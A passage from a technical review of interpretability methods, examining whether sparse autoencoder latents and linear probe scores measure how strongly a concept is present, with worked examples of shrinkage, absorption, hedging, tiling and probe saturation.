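Each training step takes about 50% more computation than one for a standard SAE of the same size, so the comparison gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents. The table shows some results for the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a language model from Google. "Loss recovered" is 0% if replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction harms the model's predictions as much as replacing it with zeros, and 100% if it does no harm.

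| SAE | Active latents per token | Loss recovered | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.7 | 78.4% | 0.76 |
| Standard | 32.6 | 86.0% | 0.80 |
| Gated | 9.0 | 80.2% | 1.01 |
| Gated | 18.7 | 86.6% | 1.02 |

Here the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for similar fidelity, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the same at many other sites. The Gated SAEs' γ, the measure of overall reconstruction bias from the previous section, was also close to 1. Some SAEs with weak penalties were exceptions, including a Gated SAE at layer 6 with a γ of 2.56, so γ needs checking for each SAE.

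We should generally expect a γ near 1 from any SAE that can change the scale of its readings without changing its penalty, because training can multiply all the readings by a constant if that would reduce the squared error. The result therefore confirms only that the L1 penalty no longer affects the overall scale.

### JumpReLU and its threshold

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use a single path and learn the threshold θ directly:

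JumpReLU(z) = z × H(z − θ)

H is a step function that equals 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The loss is the squared error plus an L0 penalty, which is λ times the number of active latents.

This loss has the same problem with gradients. For a single input, moving θ slightly changes nothing unless z happens to be almost exactly at the threshold. Across many inputs, though, raising θ switches off the few latents just above it, so the average loss changes smoothly:

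slope of the average loss = (extra error from switching off a latent at θ − λ) × density of pre-activations at θ

In the one-feature example, switching off a latent at the threshold adds θ² to the squared error and removes a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.25 and θ = 0.4, the error rises by 0.16 and the penalty falls by 0.25, so training raises the threshold. With θ = 0.6, the error rises by 0.36, which is more than the penalty falls, so training lowers the threshold. The two changes are equal in size at θ = 0.5.

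To estimate this slope, *Jumping Ahead* uses pseudo-derivatives, which are made-up slopes that replace the missing gradients at the steps. When z is within ε/2 of the threshold, the slope with respect to θ is −1/ε for the step in the penalty and −θ/ε for the JumpReLU function. Outside that range, both are zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that averaging these gradients over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the true slope. A small ε makes the estimate noisy because few inputs fall within the range, and a large ε makes it biased. They used ε = 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses the same form of pseudo-derivative for its JumpReLU SAEs.

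The L0 penalty sends gradients only to the thresholds. Reconstruction error alone trains the encoder and decoder weights, so the penalty does not lower the activations of active latents.

*Jumping Ahead* compares JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on 8 billion tokens at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. With the same number of active latents, the JumpReLU SAEs disturbed the model's predictions less than the Gated ones did, and as much as the TopK ones or slightly less. Gated SAEs with shared weights compute the same kind of function as JumpReLU SAEs, so the difference must come from how they were trained. The comparison measures how well the SAEs preserve the original activations and predictions, not how accurate individual readings are.

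JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of all latents, or about 80 per SAE.

### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on k-sparse autoencoders and trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. The main loss is the squared error, and researchers can set the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ.

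TopK uses the same k for a token with two features and a token with a hundred, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal". BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*).

### The "rescale and shift" test

The new designs could perform better because their activations are no longer too small, or because they learn better feature directions. To separate these explanations, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a standard SAE for a one-layer language model, froze its weights, and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. The resulting SAE had the same form as a Gated SAE but kept the directions learned under the L1 penalty.

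The repair removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage in fidelity, so most of the gain must come from better encoder or decoder directions. This fits Gao and colleagues' test, in which refinement closed only part of the gap between standard and TopK SAEs.

Another experiment suggests that the encoder matters more than the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a slower algorithm that searches for a good combination of directions. The gated dictionaries then performed only slightly better than the standard ones at most levels of sparsity. The best standard dictionary, from an SAE with about 99 active latents, performed about as well as the best gated one, from an SAE with about 20.

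*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) hypothesizes that L1 and TopK SAEs score differently on a set of benchmarks because shrinkage itself may cause L1 SAEs to learn different and possibly less faithful features.

Applying a scale and an offset together can restore the ratios between activation strengths, so the correction can matter when comparing strengths even if it improves fidelity only slightly. But the corrected values still measure strength along directions that the L1 penalty helped to shape.

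### The dead zone and the jump

All of these designs still have a dead zone, a range of strengths below the cut-off where the reading is zero. This can badly distort averages. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.4 on nine tokens and 0.6 on a tenth. Its true average is 0.42, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the average reading is 0.06.

Lowering the cut-off after training may not recover the weak features. When Gao and colleagues kept more latents than a TopK SAE had used in training, the reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became much worse. Training on two values of k at once, such as k and 4k, fixed this but made performance at k slightly worse.

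Hard thresholding also makes the reading jump at the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, raising a feature's strength from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the reading from 0 to 0.51, whereas under the L1 penalty it would change from 0 to 0.01. False detections cause larger errors too. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 1, interference from other features still makes the latent fire on 16% of the inputs without the feature. When it does, the reading averages about 1.5 with JumpReLU, compared with 0.5 for a ReLU with the same cut-off.

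Noise near the threshold can make weak features look too strong. Suppose a feature's true strength and the latent's threshold are both 0.5, and the pre-activation has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The latent fires only when the noise is positive, so its average activation is 0.58 when it fires and 0.29 when the zeros are included. Neither equals the true 0.5, and which error matters depends on whether a researcher averages over all tokens or only those where the latent fires.

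Wieciech and colleagues measured the jump in SAEs for two small language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Their design extends the Gated SAE so that each latent can activate positively or negatively, with a dead zone between the two. Across six sites, the median jump was 19% to 66% of a latent's typical nonzero activation. At most 4% of latents rose from zero without a jump.

They also found that, on average, only 0.02% to 0.06% of tokens were within a twentieth of a standard deviation of one of a latent's thresholds. But about 64 of these SAEs' 16,384 latents were active on each token, so the average latent fired on about 0.4% of tokens. The number of borderline tokens was therefore about 6% to 16% of the number on which a latent fired, which is enough to affect comparisons between individual tokens.

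### Competition between features

Another weakness of TopK is that the cut-off depends on which other features are present. With k = 2, a token with features of strength 3, 1 and 0.6 gets readings of 3, 1 and 0. If the feature of strength 0.6 occurs alone, its reading is 0.6, and the second slot goes to the latent with the next-largest pre-activation, even if that is only interference. A feature of constant strength could therefore seem to fade as a text becomes more complex. In BatchTopK, the reading can also depend on the other inputs in the batch.

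A fixed threshold solves this problem because whether a latent fires no longer depends on how strong the others are. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 TopK-based SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B and then converted them to JumpReLU, with a threshold that keeps k latents active on average. They also rescaled every decoder direction to length one and adjusted the encoder to match, so that a latent's activation equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction.

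Gao and colleagues found that when a fixed threshold replaced TopK after training, it reconstructed activations as well as TopK as long as the average number of active latents did not exceed the k used in training. Above that number, the fixed threshold did worse.

Some newer designs bring back the old problems. Wang and colleagues use a function called sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold for each input so that the resulting readings add up to 1. For example, scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 become readings of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the first score rises to 1.4, the readings become 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the second reading halves although its score has not changed. When only one concept passes the threshold, its reading is always 1, whatever its score.

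On GPT-2 small, a sparsemax SAE with 3,072 latents had a normalized reconstruction error of 0.005, compared with 0.014 for TopK. A design can therefore reconstruct activations more accurately while its readings become less useful for measuring amount.

### Bias in recent SAEs

By late 2024, the largest SAE projects used different activation functions. He et al. list ReLU for Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, TopK for OpenAI's on GPT-4, and JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, Google's set of SAEs for Gemma 2. Later research still uses these designs. *Sparse but Wrong* focuses on JumpReLU and BatchTopK, and argues that SAEs learn incorrect features when the number of active latents is wrong. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compares ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK with two designs that allow negative activations.

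Removing the L1 penalty does not guarantee accurate readings. In Bal's synthetic test, a TopK SAE's readings had no overall bias, but some were too high and others too low.

Wieciech and colleagues reported a calibration slope for each latent they examined in real language models. In their synthetic test, this slope is the multiplier that makes the readings match the planted amounts, so the ideal value is 1. Their gated design came close to 1 on the synthetic data, but its median slope on real activations was between 1.9 and 3.2, depending on the site. AbsTopK, which keeps the k pre-activations furthest from zero and preserves their signs, had a median of 1.00 at every site.

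If the slopes mean the same thing on real activations, a typical latent in the gated design shows only a third to a half of the true amount. Wieciech and colleagues attribute this to errors in selecting which latents fire, not to L1 shrinkage. They also say AbsTopK automatically has a slope of 1 because it has no learned dead zone, so the slope is not evidence of better calibration.

The variation between latents may matter more than the median. In the smaller gated SAE for Pythia-1B's attention output, the middle 80% of slopes ranged from 1.6 to 8.2. If these are gain errors, the same reading from two latents could represent amounts that differ by a factor of five.

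Errors like these can occur even when γ is 1. Suppose two latents have almost the same direction and split a feature of strength 3, so that each reads 1.5. The reconstruction is correct, so γ is 1, but each latent shows half of the feature's strength.

Negative activations let one latent respond to both features of an opposite pair, which the TopK latents in Bal's audit could not do. But a latent's negative and positive sides do not necessarily represent less and more of one concept. Wieciech and colleagues had two language models judge what made each side of 150 latents fire, without telling them which design a latent came from. The judges agreed on 135 latents, and only 2 of those had sides with clearly opposite meanings. In 64% of cases the two sides were unrelated, about the same share as for random pairs. An activation of −2 on such a latent usually means that a different feature is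 present, not that there is a negative amount of the first one.

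## Does a corrected feature activation track how strongly a concept is present?

A feature activation can be accurate as a coefficient for rebuilding the activation vector, or as a measure of how much of a concept is present. Removing shrinkage helps only with the first kind of accuracy. The second also requires that the latent's direction matches the concept, that the latent fires whenever the concept is present, and that no other latent represents part of the concept. Dead zones and competition in TopK SAEs already make activations unreliable measures for weak features, but the problems below affect strong ones too.

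Even the coefficients that best reconstruct an activation may not be unique. Suppose an activation has a component of length 10 along some direction. A latent aligned with that direction can reconstruct the component with an activation of 10. Two latents that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the direction, and whose other components cancel, can reconstruct it just as well with activations of 6.25 each. The TopK loss is the same for both solutions if they fit within the limit on active latents. An L1 penalty is lower for the single latent, because the two latents' activations sum to 12.5.

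Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found this problem in language models where a few huge activation values put most of the variance along one direction. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in a second training run. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised the share of these latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, and hardly changed sparsity or reconstruction. The L1 penalty, which biases activations, can therefore also affect which latents an SAE learns.

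### Absorption

Some features imply others. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so an SAE could represent it with two latents, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". But if the "short" latent's direction also includes the "starts with S" feature, the SAE can represent the word with that latent alone. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

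Let p be the direction of the general feature and c the direction of the specific one, at right angles and each with strength 1. Absorption by an amount δ, between 0 and 1, changes the SAE as follows:

general latent: reads p·h − δ(c·h), adds p to the reconstruction

specific latent: reads c·h, adds c + δp to the reconstruction

When both features are present, the general latent's activation is 1 − δ and the specific one's is 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + c + δp, which equals p + c for every δ. But the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the L1 penalty is lowest at full absorption. If the specific latent's direction must have length one, the sum still falls, but only to 1.41. Full absorption also lowers an L0 penalty, because only one latent is active instead of two.

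Chanin and colleagues looked for this in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. But the latent did not fire on "short", even though a linear probe could read the first letter from the same activation.

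Latent 1085, which is specific to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting it to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. That effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

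Absorption can also be partial. In a synthetic test, they let the strength of the general feature vary and obtained these readings:

| True strength, general | True strength, specific | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The general latent's readings fit the general feature's strength minus 0.78, with a floor at zero, but only when the specific feature is present. The specific latent then adds back a nearly constant 0.78 of the general feature, however strong the general feature is. In that case, a 10% drop in the general feature, from 1.00 to 0.90, almost halves the general latent's reading.

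Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, which have no L1 shrinkage. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only cases where the general latents do not fire at all and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. It therefore misses partial absorption, the kind that matters most for comparing activation sizes.

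### Hedging

When an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own, a latent can mix in part of a correlated feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this error hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two features at right angles, each with strength 1. The first was present on 25% of inputs, and the second occurred only alongside it, on a fifth of those inputs. The latent mostly followed the first feature but mixed in the second at about a quarter of the weight.

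Mixing the second feature into the latent reduces the squared error. If we ignore the penalty and the constant vector, a latent that represents only the first feature has an error of 1 on the 5% of inputs with both features, so its average error is 0.05. Adding the second feature at a weight of 0.24 lowers the average to 0.038. But the latent's reading is now 0.97 when the first feature is alone and 1.20 when both are present, although the first feature is equally strong in both cases. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second, which would lower the reading instead.

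Removing the L1 penalty does not prevent hedging and may make it worse. In the synthetic test, a strong L1 penalty prevented hedging when the two features were correlated but could each occur alone. In Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than L1 SAEs.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, then training it further alongside a copy without the new latents. They measured how far the new latents had shifted the old directions and subtracted the shift expected by chance. Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried. Making an SAE wider reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation separately, reduce absorption but hedge more because their inner groups are small.

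### Tiling of curved quantities

A quantity may also follow a curve in activation space, so that no single direction represents it. An SAE can cover the curve with several latents that each respond to one stretch, which is called tiling. Suppose temperatures from 0 to 40 °C are evenly spaced along a third of a circle with radius 1, and three latents point to 0, 20 and 40 °C. The following coefficients rebuild all five points exactly:

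| Temperature | Latent at 0 °C | Latent at 20 °C | Latent at 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 °C | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 20 °C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 °C | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 40 °C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There is no shrinkage here, but no single latent measures temperature. The middle latent's activation rises and then falls as the temperature increases, so a reading of 0.58 could mean either 10 or 30 °C. Identifying the temperature requires combining the three readings.

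Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 latents on points from a circle. The latents tiled the circle, each firing on its own arc, and the SAEs with more latents divided it more finely.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B with five SAE designs, including L1, JumpReLU and TopK. For days of the week, different latents responded most strongly to different days. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that carried information about the decade and others that responded to the last digit. The last-digit latents peaked every ten years, so one could have the same activation for 1917 and 1987.

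Ideally, an SAE would represent such a shape with only as many latents as the shape has dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues found that the SAEs spread each shape over many more latents, some of them redundant. This happened even though all the SAEs they analysed reconstructed the activations well, explaining more than 85% of the variance.

When Michaud and colleagues also varied the points' distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, their SAEs no longer tiled the shape. The researchers did not determine how often real models have this geometry.

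### Specificity at high and low activations

Activation size can still be evidence of whether a concept is present. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a latent for Arabic script in a one-layer language model. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The share was 25% when the latent was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5.

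These percentages give the probability that the concept is present. Even the weakest activations were informative, since 25% is about 190 times the base rate. But a token is either in Arabic script or not, so an activation of 10 cannot indicate twice as much Arabic as an activation of 5.

The same study compared activations with scores for how much more likely a piece of text was in a given context than in the data overall. The correlations were 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The base64 score was probably too broad, because it picked up other kinds of code. These scores also measure evidence that a context is present.

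An annotator rated 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The latents' interpretations fitted higher activation ranges better than lower ones. Bricken and colleagues suggested that this might be because a latent points at a slight angle to the true feature. For example, if a latent has a cosine of 0.3 with an unrelated feature, that feature could produce an activation of 0.6 at a strength of 2, but it would need a strength of 30 to produce an activation of 9.

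Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, removed activation size by training SAEs whose activations could only be 0 or 1, because many ordinary latents are interpretable only when they fire strongly. The binary latents scored higher for interpretability, but reconstruction was worse. Once the interpretability scores were adjusted for how often latents fire, this reversed, with ordinary SAEs slightly ahead. Activation sizes therefore contain information needed for reconstruction, and removing them did not clearly make the latents more interpretable.

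*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) by default records only whether a concept is present, on the grounds that activation size is not yet well understood. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) sets a stricter standard for fully explaining a latent. A researcher must show when the latent fires, and must either explain why it fires as strongly as it does or argue that the strength does not matter.

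High activations may be more specific within one latent, but this does not hold across latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction tend to be less clearly tied to one concept. The pattern also appeared in synthetic data with known concepts, so it does not depend on using a language model to interpret the latents.

### Graded tests

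A direct test would compare a latent's activations with graded labels on texts that differ only in how much of the concept they contain. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses graded human ratings of how typical something is of its category, but compares them with which latents fire, not how strongly they fire. The correlations were weak and not substantially better for the SAE than for the model's original activations, so the mismatch with human ratings may come from the model itself.

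Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tested activation size, but against the number of related concepts present. Their theory concerns a form of absorption in which a general latent replaces several specific ones. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present, and each adds a shared "fruit" direction of length 1 and a part of its own with length α. Under an L0 penalty, separate latents cost λk and reconstruct everything. A single fruit latent with an activation of k costs only λ, but losing the individual parts adds a squared error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when

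λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.33 for four. An SAE that uses only the fruit latent gets a reading of 2 for an apple and a pear, which counts the fruits but doesn't measure how strongly either is present.

To test this in Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues combined stored activations for one to four specific concepts and ran an SAE on the result. At layer 6, the activation for the general concept rose with the number of specific ones, with a rank correlation of 0.963. This supports the order, at least for artificial combinations. But if each specific concept adds its own share of the general concept's direction, as in the theory, almost any linear reading would rise. Mentioning more fruits in a real sentence might not raise the activation in the same way.

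### Random baselines

Researchers often support their interpretation of a latent with high scores on standard SAE tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with partly random weights would score just as well. One baseline froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder weights at theirs. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more.

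The table shows the main results for the soft-frozen SAEs.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results do not mean that random directions are as good as trained ones. The soft-frozen SAEs could still learn a lot, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random direction can also have a cosine of about 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to the random one. The fully frozen versions did worse on some tests. With random decoder directions, a JumpReLU SAE explained only 58% of the variance, and a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.57 to 0.62 for editing.

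The tests still give little support for treating the size of an activation as a measure of how strongly a concept is present. In the interpretability test, a language model predicts only whether a latent fires on a text. A latent could pass even if its direction mixes several concepts, and its activation would then depend on all of them.

Good reconstruction also doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features. Korznikov and colleagues also trained four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. They use their results to criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, and do not conclude that SAEs cannot work.

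### Order without spacing

For many latents, a strong activation is still better evidence of the concept than a weak one. But ranking texts by activation can fail when the context changes. In the partial absorption example, the latent for a general feature of strength 1.00 activates at 0.22 when the specific feature is present, but it would activate at about 0.5 if the general feature had half the strength and occurred alone. With tiling, activation ranks texts correctly only on one side of a latent's peak.

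A researcher can sometimes recover a concept's strength by adding up what all the latents contribute along the concept's direction. In the absorption example, the general latent's 0.22 and the specific latent's 0.78 add up to the correct 1.00. When the true strength is 0.90, the contributions are 0.12 and 0.78, which again add up to the correct value. But this requires knowing the concept's direction first, and a researcher who has found it with a linear probe could use the probe's score instead.

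## When do probe scores stop distinguishing more from less?

A linear probe avoids some problems of SAE latents because researchers train it on one chosen concept and no latent can absorb part of its score. But its scores can still flatten at both ends, and their scale depends partly on how long training lasted.

### From projection to probability

A logistic probe multiplies the activation's projection on the probe's direction by the length of its weights w, then adds the constant b. This gives the logit z, which the sigmoid turns into a probability p:

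z = ‖w‖ × projection + b

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The probe's logit is linear in the projection, so the score's curvature comes entirely from the sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1.

| Logit | Probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

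Raising a logit from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02 to the probability. A monitor that records two decimal places shows 1.00 for every logit above about 5.3 and 0.00 for every logit below about −5.3. The probability's distance from 0.5 is proportional to the logit within 10% only for probabilities between about 0.24 and 0.76.

Averaging probabilities can rank sets of scores in the wrong order, as with the saturating curve in the first section. Logits of 8 and 0 have a higher mean than two logits of 2 (4 versus 2), but a lower mean probability (0.75 versus 0.88).

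The formula z = ln(p/(1 − p)) recovers the logit if the software kept enough digits. Using logits therefore removes the sigmoid's saturation but doesn't give the readings a meaningful unit.

### Why the logit has no fixed scale

Training reduces the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Suppose every positive example has a projection of 1, every negative one has −1, and b is zero. With a weight of w, the loss per example is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which always falls as w increases. It is 0.313 for a weight of 1, 0.018 for 4 and 0.0003 for 8.

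The same happens whenever a flat boundary can completely separate the two classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that gradient descent then makes the weights grow without limit while their direction settles. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the direction very slowly approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

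In the example, gradient descent in small steps brings the weight to about 4.6 after 100 units of training time and 9.2 after 10,000. For a text with a projection of 0.5, the longer training raises the logit from 2.3 to 4.6 and the probability from 0.91 to 0.99, although the text's activation and the probe's direction stay the same. Stopping early or penalizing large weights keeps the logits finite, but their scale then depends partly on the stopping rule or the penalty.

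Yes-or-no labels also don't specify how far apart a probe should place the positive examples. Suppose activations store severity and the presence of an alarming word along two perpendicular directions. The harmless training texts have a severity of 0 and lack the word, while the mild and severe texts have severities of 1 and 3 and contain it. The probe with the widest margin between the two classes weights severity and the word equally, and its logits for harmless, mild and severe texts are −1, 1 and 3. The logit rises by 2 from harmless to mild and by 2 again from mild to severe, even though the second increase in severity is twice as large.

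### Evidence, calibration and amount

A logit measures how strongly the evidence favours one class, which can differ from how much of the property is present. An injury probe should give a high logit to a clear description of a paper cut and a lower one to an ambiguous description of what might be a fatal fall.

Even when evidence and amount rise together, the gain depends on the noise. If the projections of two equally common classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, the ideal logit is

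z = (gap between the class means ÷ variance) × distance from their midpoint

Halving the standard deviation of the noise makes the same distance count four times as much, because the classes overlap less.

A calibrated probe's scores need not be proportional to how much of the property a text has. A probe is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are positive. This depends on how common positives are. If a score of 0.8 is correct when half of all texts are positive, the correct probability for the same text is about 4% when only 1% are, even though the amount of the property in the text is the same. A calibrated probe may also score both mild and severe cases at 0.99 if both clearly belong to the positive class.

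### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations that could lead to significant harm. For training, GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 texts in several languages and styles, then rated the stakes of each from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded texts rated 4 to 7 and those on which GPT-4o was not confident. They labelled the remaining texts low-stakes if rated 1 to 3 and high-stakes if rated 8 to 10.

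The probes were therefore trained without middling cases, and a text rated 8 had the same label as one rated 10. The scale of the logits was also partly arbitrary. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, and a flat boundary in that many dimensions can separate 8,000 points under any labelling, unless the points line up in a special way. The size of the logits from a probe on average activations must then depend on settings such as when training stops.

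On six external datasets, the best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for logits and probabilities and doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

McKenzie and colleagues also plotted calibration curves for three kinds of probe, comparing their scores with GPT-4o's ratings. Most of the curves were above the line of perfect calibration, so the probes tended to underestimate the stakes relative to GPT-4o. Calibration was particularly poor on posts about mental health and on a small set of conversations between doctors and patients.

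These curves don't show how the probes respond to intermediate stakes, because the researchers had removed the intermediate texts from the evaluation data too. If texts with a score of 0.4 were high-stakes 60% of the time, the group would contain some texts rated low and some rated high, but none moderately risky. Adding 0.81 to the logit would correct that error but wouldn't change the spacing between logits.

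The reference ratings are also imprecise. When the researchers rated a sample themselves, they differed from each other by 1.69 points on average and from GPT-4o by 1.57. Even a probe that reproduced GPT-4o's ratings perfectly would not establish whether a 9 is really more serious than an 8.

The study's proposed monitor uses both the order of probe scores and the spacing between them. It sends the texts with scores closest to the median to a larger model, a step that requires only a ranking. It then averages the probe's score with the larger model's, which McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge assumes comparable scales.

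### Projections and graded labels

A difference-in-means projection has no sigmoid, and its scale does not grow with training. If v is the difference between the positive and negative averages, a researcher can use the score

s = (h − negative average)·v ÷ ‖v‖²

This score is 0 at the average of the negative examples and 1 at the average of the positive examples. The unit is now explicit, but it still depends on which examples the researcher chose.

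*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) used this method for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, with 1,000 synthetic stories per side. With only 8 stories per side, the vectors separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two vectors built from different sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories per side, it rose above 0.99. A vector can therefore classify well with far fewer stories than it takes to get a stable direction, and two unstable directions may give the same text quite different scores.

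Scherbakov and colleagues score text by the cosine between the activation and the vector. This score can saturate too. If the rest of an activation has length 10, adding 1, 10, 20 and 40 units along the vector gives cosines of 0.10, 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97. The cosine is nearly proportional to the amount added only while the concept makes up a small part of the activation.

In *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) compared a projection with classifier scores on sentences that people rated from 1 to 9. They built the sentiment direction in a sentence-embedding model from 204 sentences rated 7 or higher and 168 rated 3 or lower. The test set included all the sentences rated between 3 and 7, so it tests intermediate amounts better than the high-stakes datasets do.

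The projection had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for the best classifier. The classifier's scores clustered at zero and the two extremes, while the projection's varied smoothly. Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers converted the classifier's output. They set every "neutral" result to 0 and otherwise used the probability of the winning class. With three classes, that probability must be at least a third, so no score could fall between 0 and 0.33. The two methods also used different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the readout.

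Another option is to train a regression probe on graded labels, so that training penalizes errors in spacing. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) did this for the difficulty of mathematics and programming problems. The best rank correlations on held-out problems were 0.88 for AMC mathematics competition problems and 0.81 for problems from Codeforces, a programming site. The best correlation was only 0.58 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose difficulty scores came from language models' attempts. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a linear probe could sort olympiad problems into difficulty levels and that it placed GSM8K problems lower on the scale, as expected.

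Regression probes also shrink their predictions towards the average, because this reduces the squared error, as with regression dilution in SAEs. If a least-squares probe's predictions have a linear correlation of r with the true labels, they rise with those labels at an average slope of r². With a correlation of 0.88, a problem one standard deviation harder than average gets a prediction only 0.77 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.58, the prediction is only 0.34 standard deviations above average.

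### Prompts that vary intensity in steps

A more direct test would change only one amount in a prompt, such as the dose of a drug. If a researcher tries many concept vectors, some of their scores will probably rise with the dose by chance. For example, if the scores for 1,036 vectors at five doses were random, about nine vectors would have scores that rose at every step.

A steady rise would not show proportionality either. Doubling a safe dose may add little danger, while doubling a high one could be fatal. The model might also store the number itself on a compressed scale.

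Using words to set the intensity is no easier, because researchers can't assume that evenly spaced words represent evenly spaced amounts to the model. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how a language model converts ten intensity words into a numerical allocation. Without further context, the words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 0.50, while "moderately" gave a lower value, 0.45. The experiment measured only outputs, so the activations might still distinguish these words.

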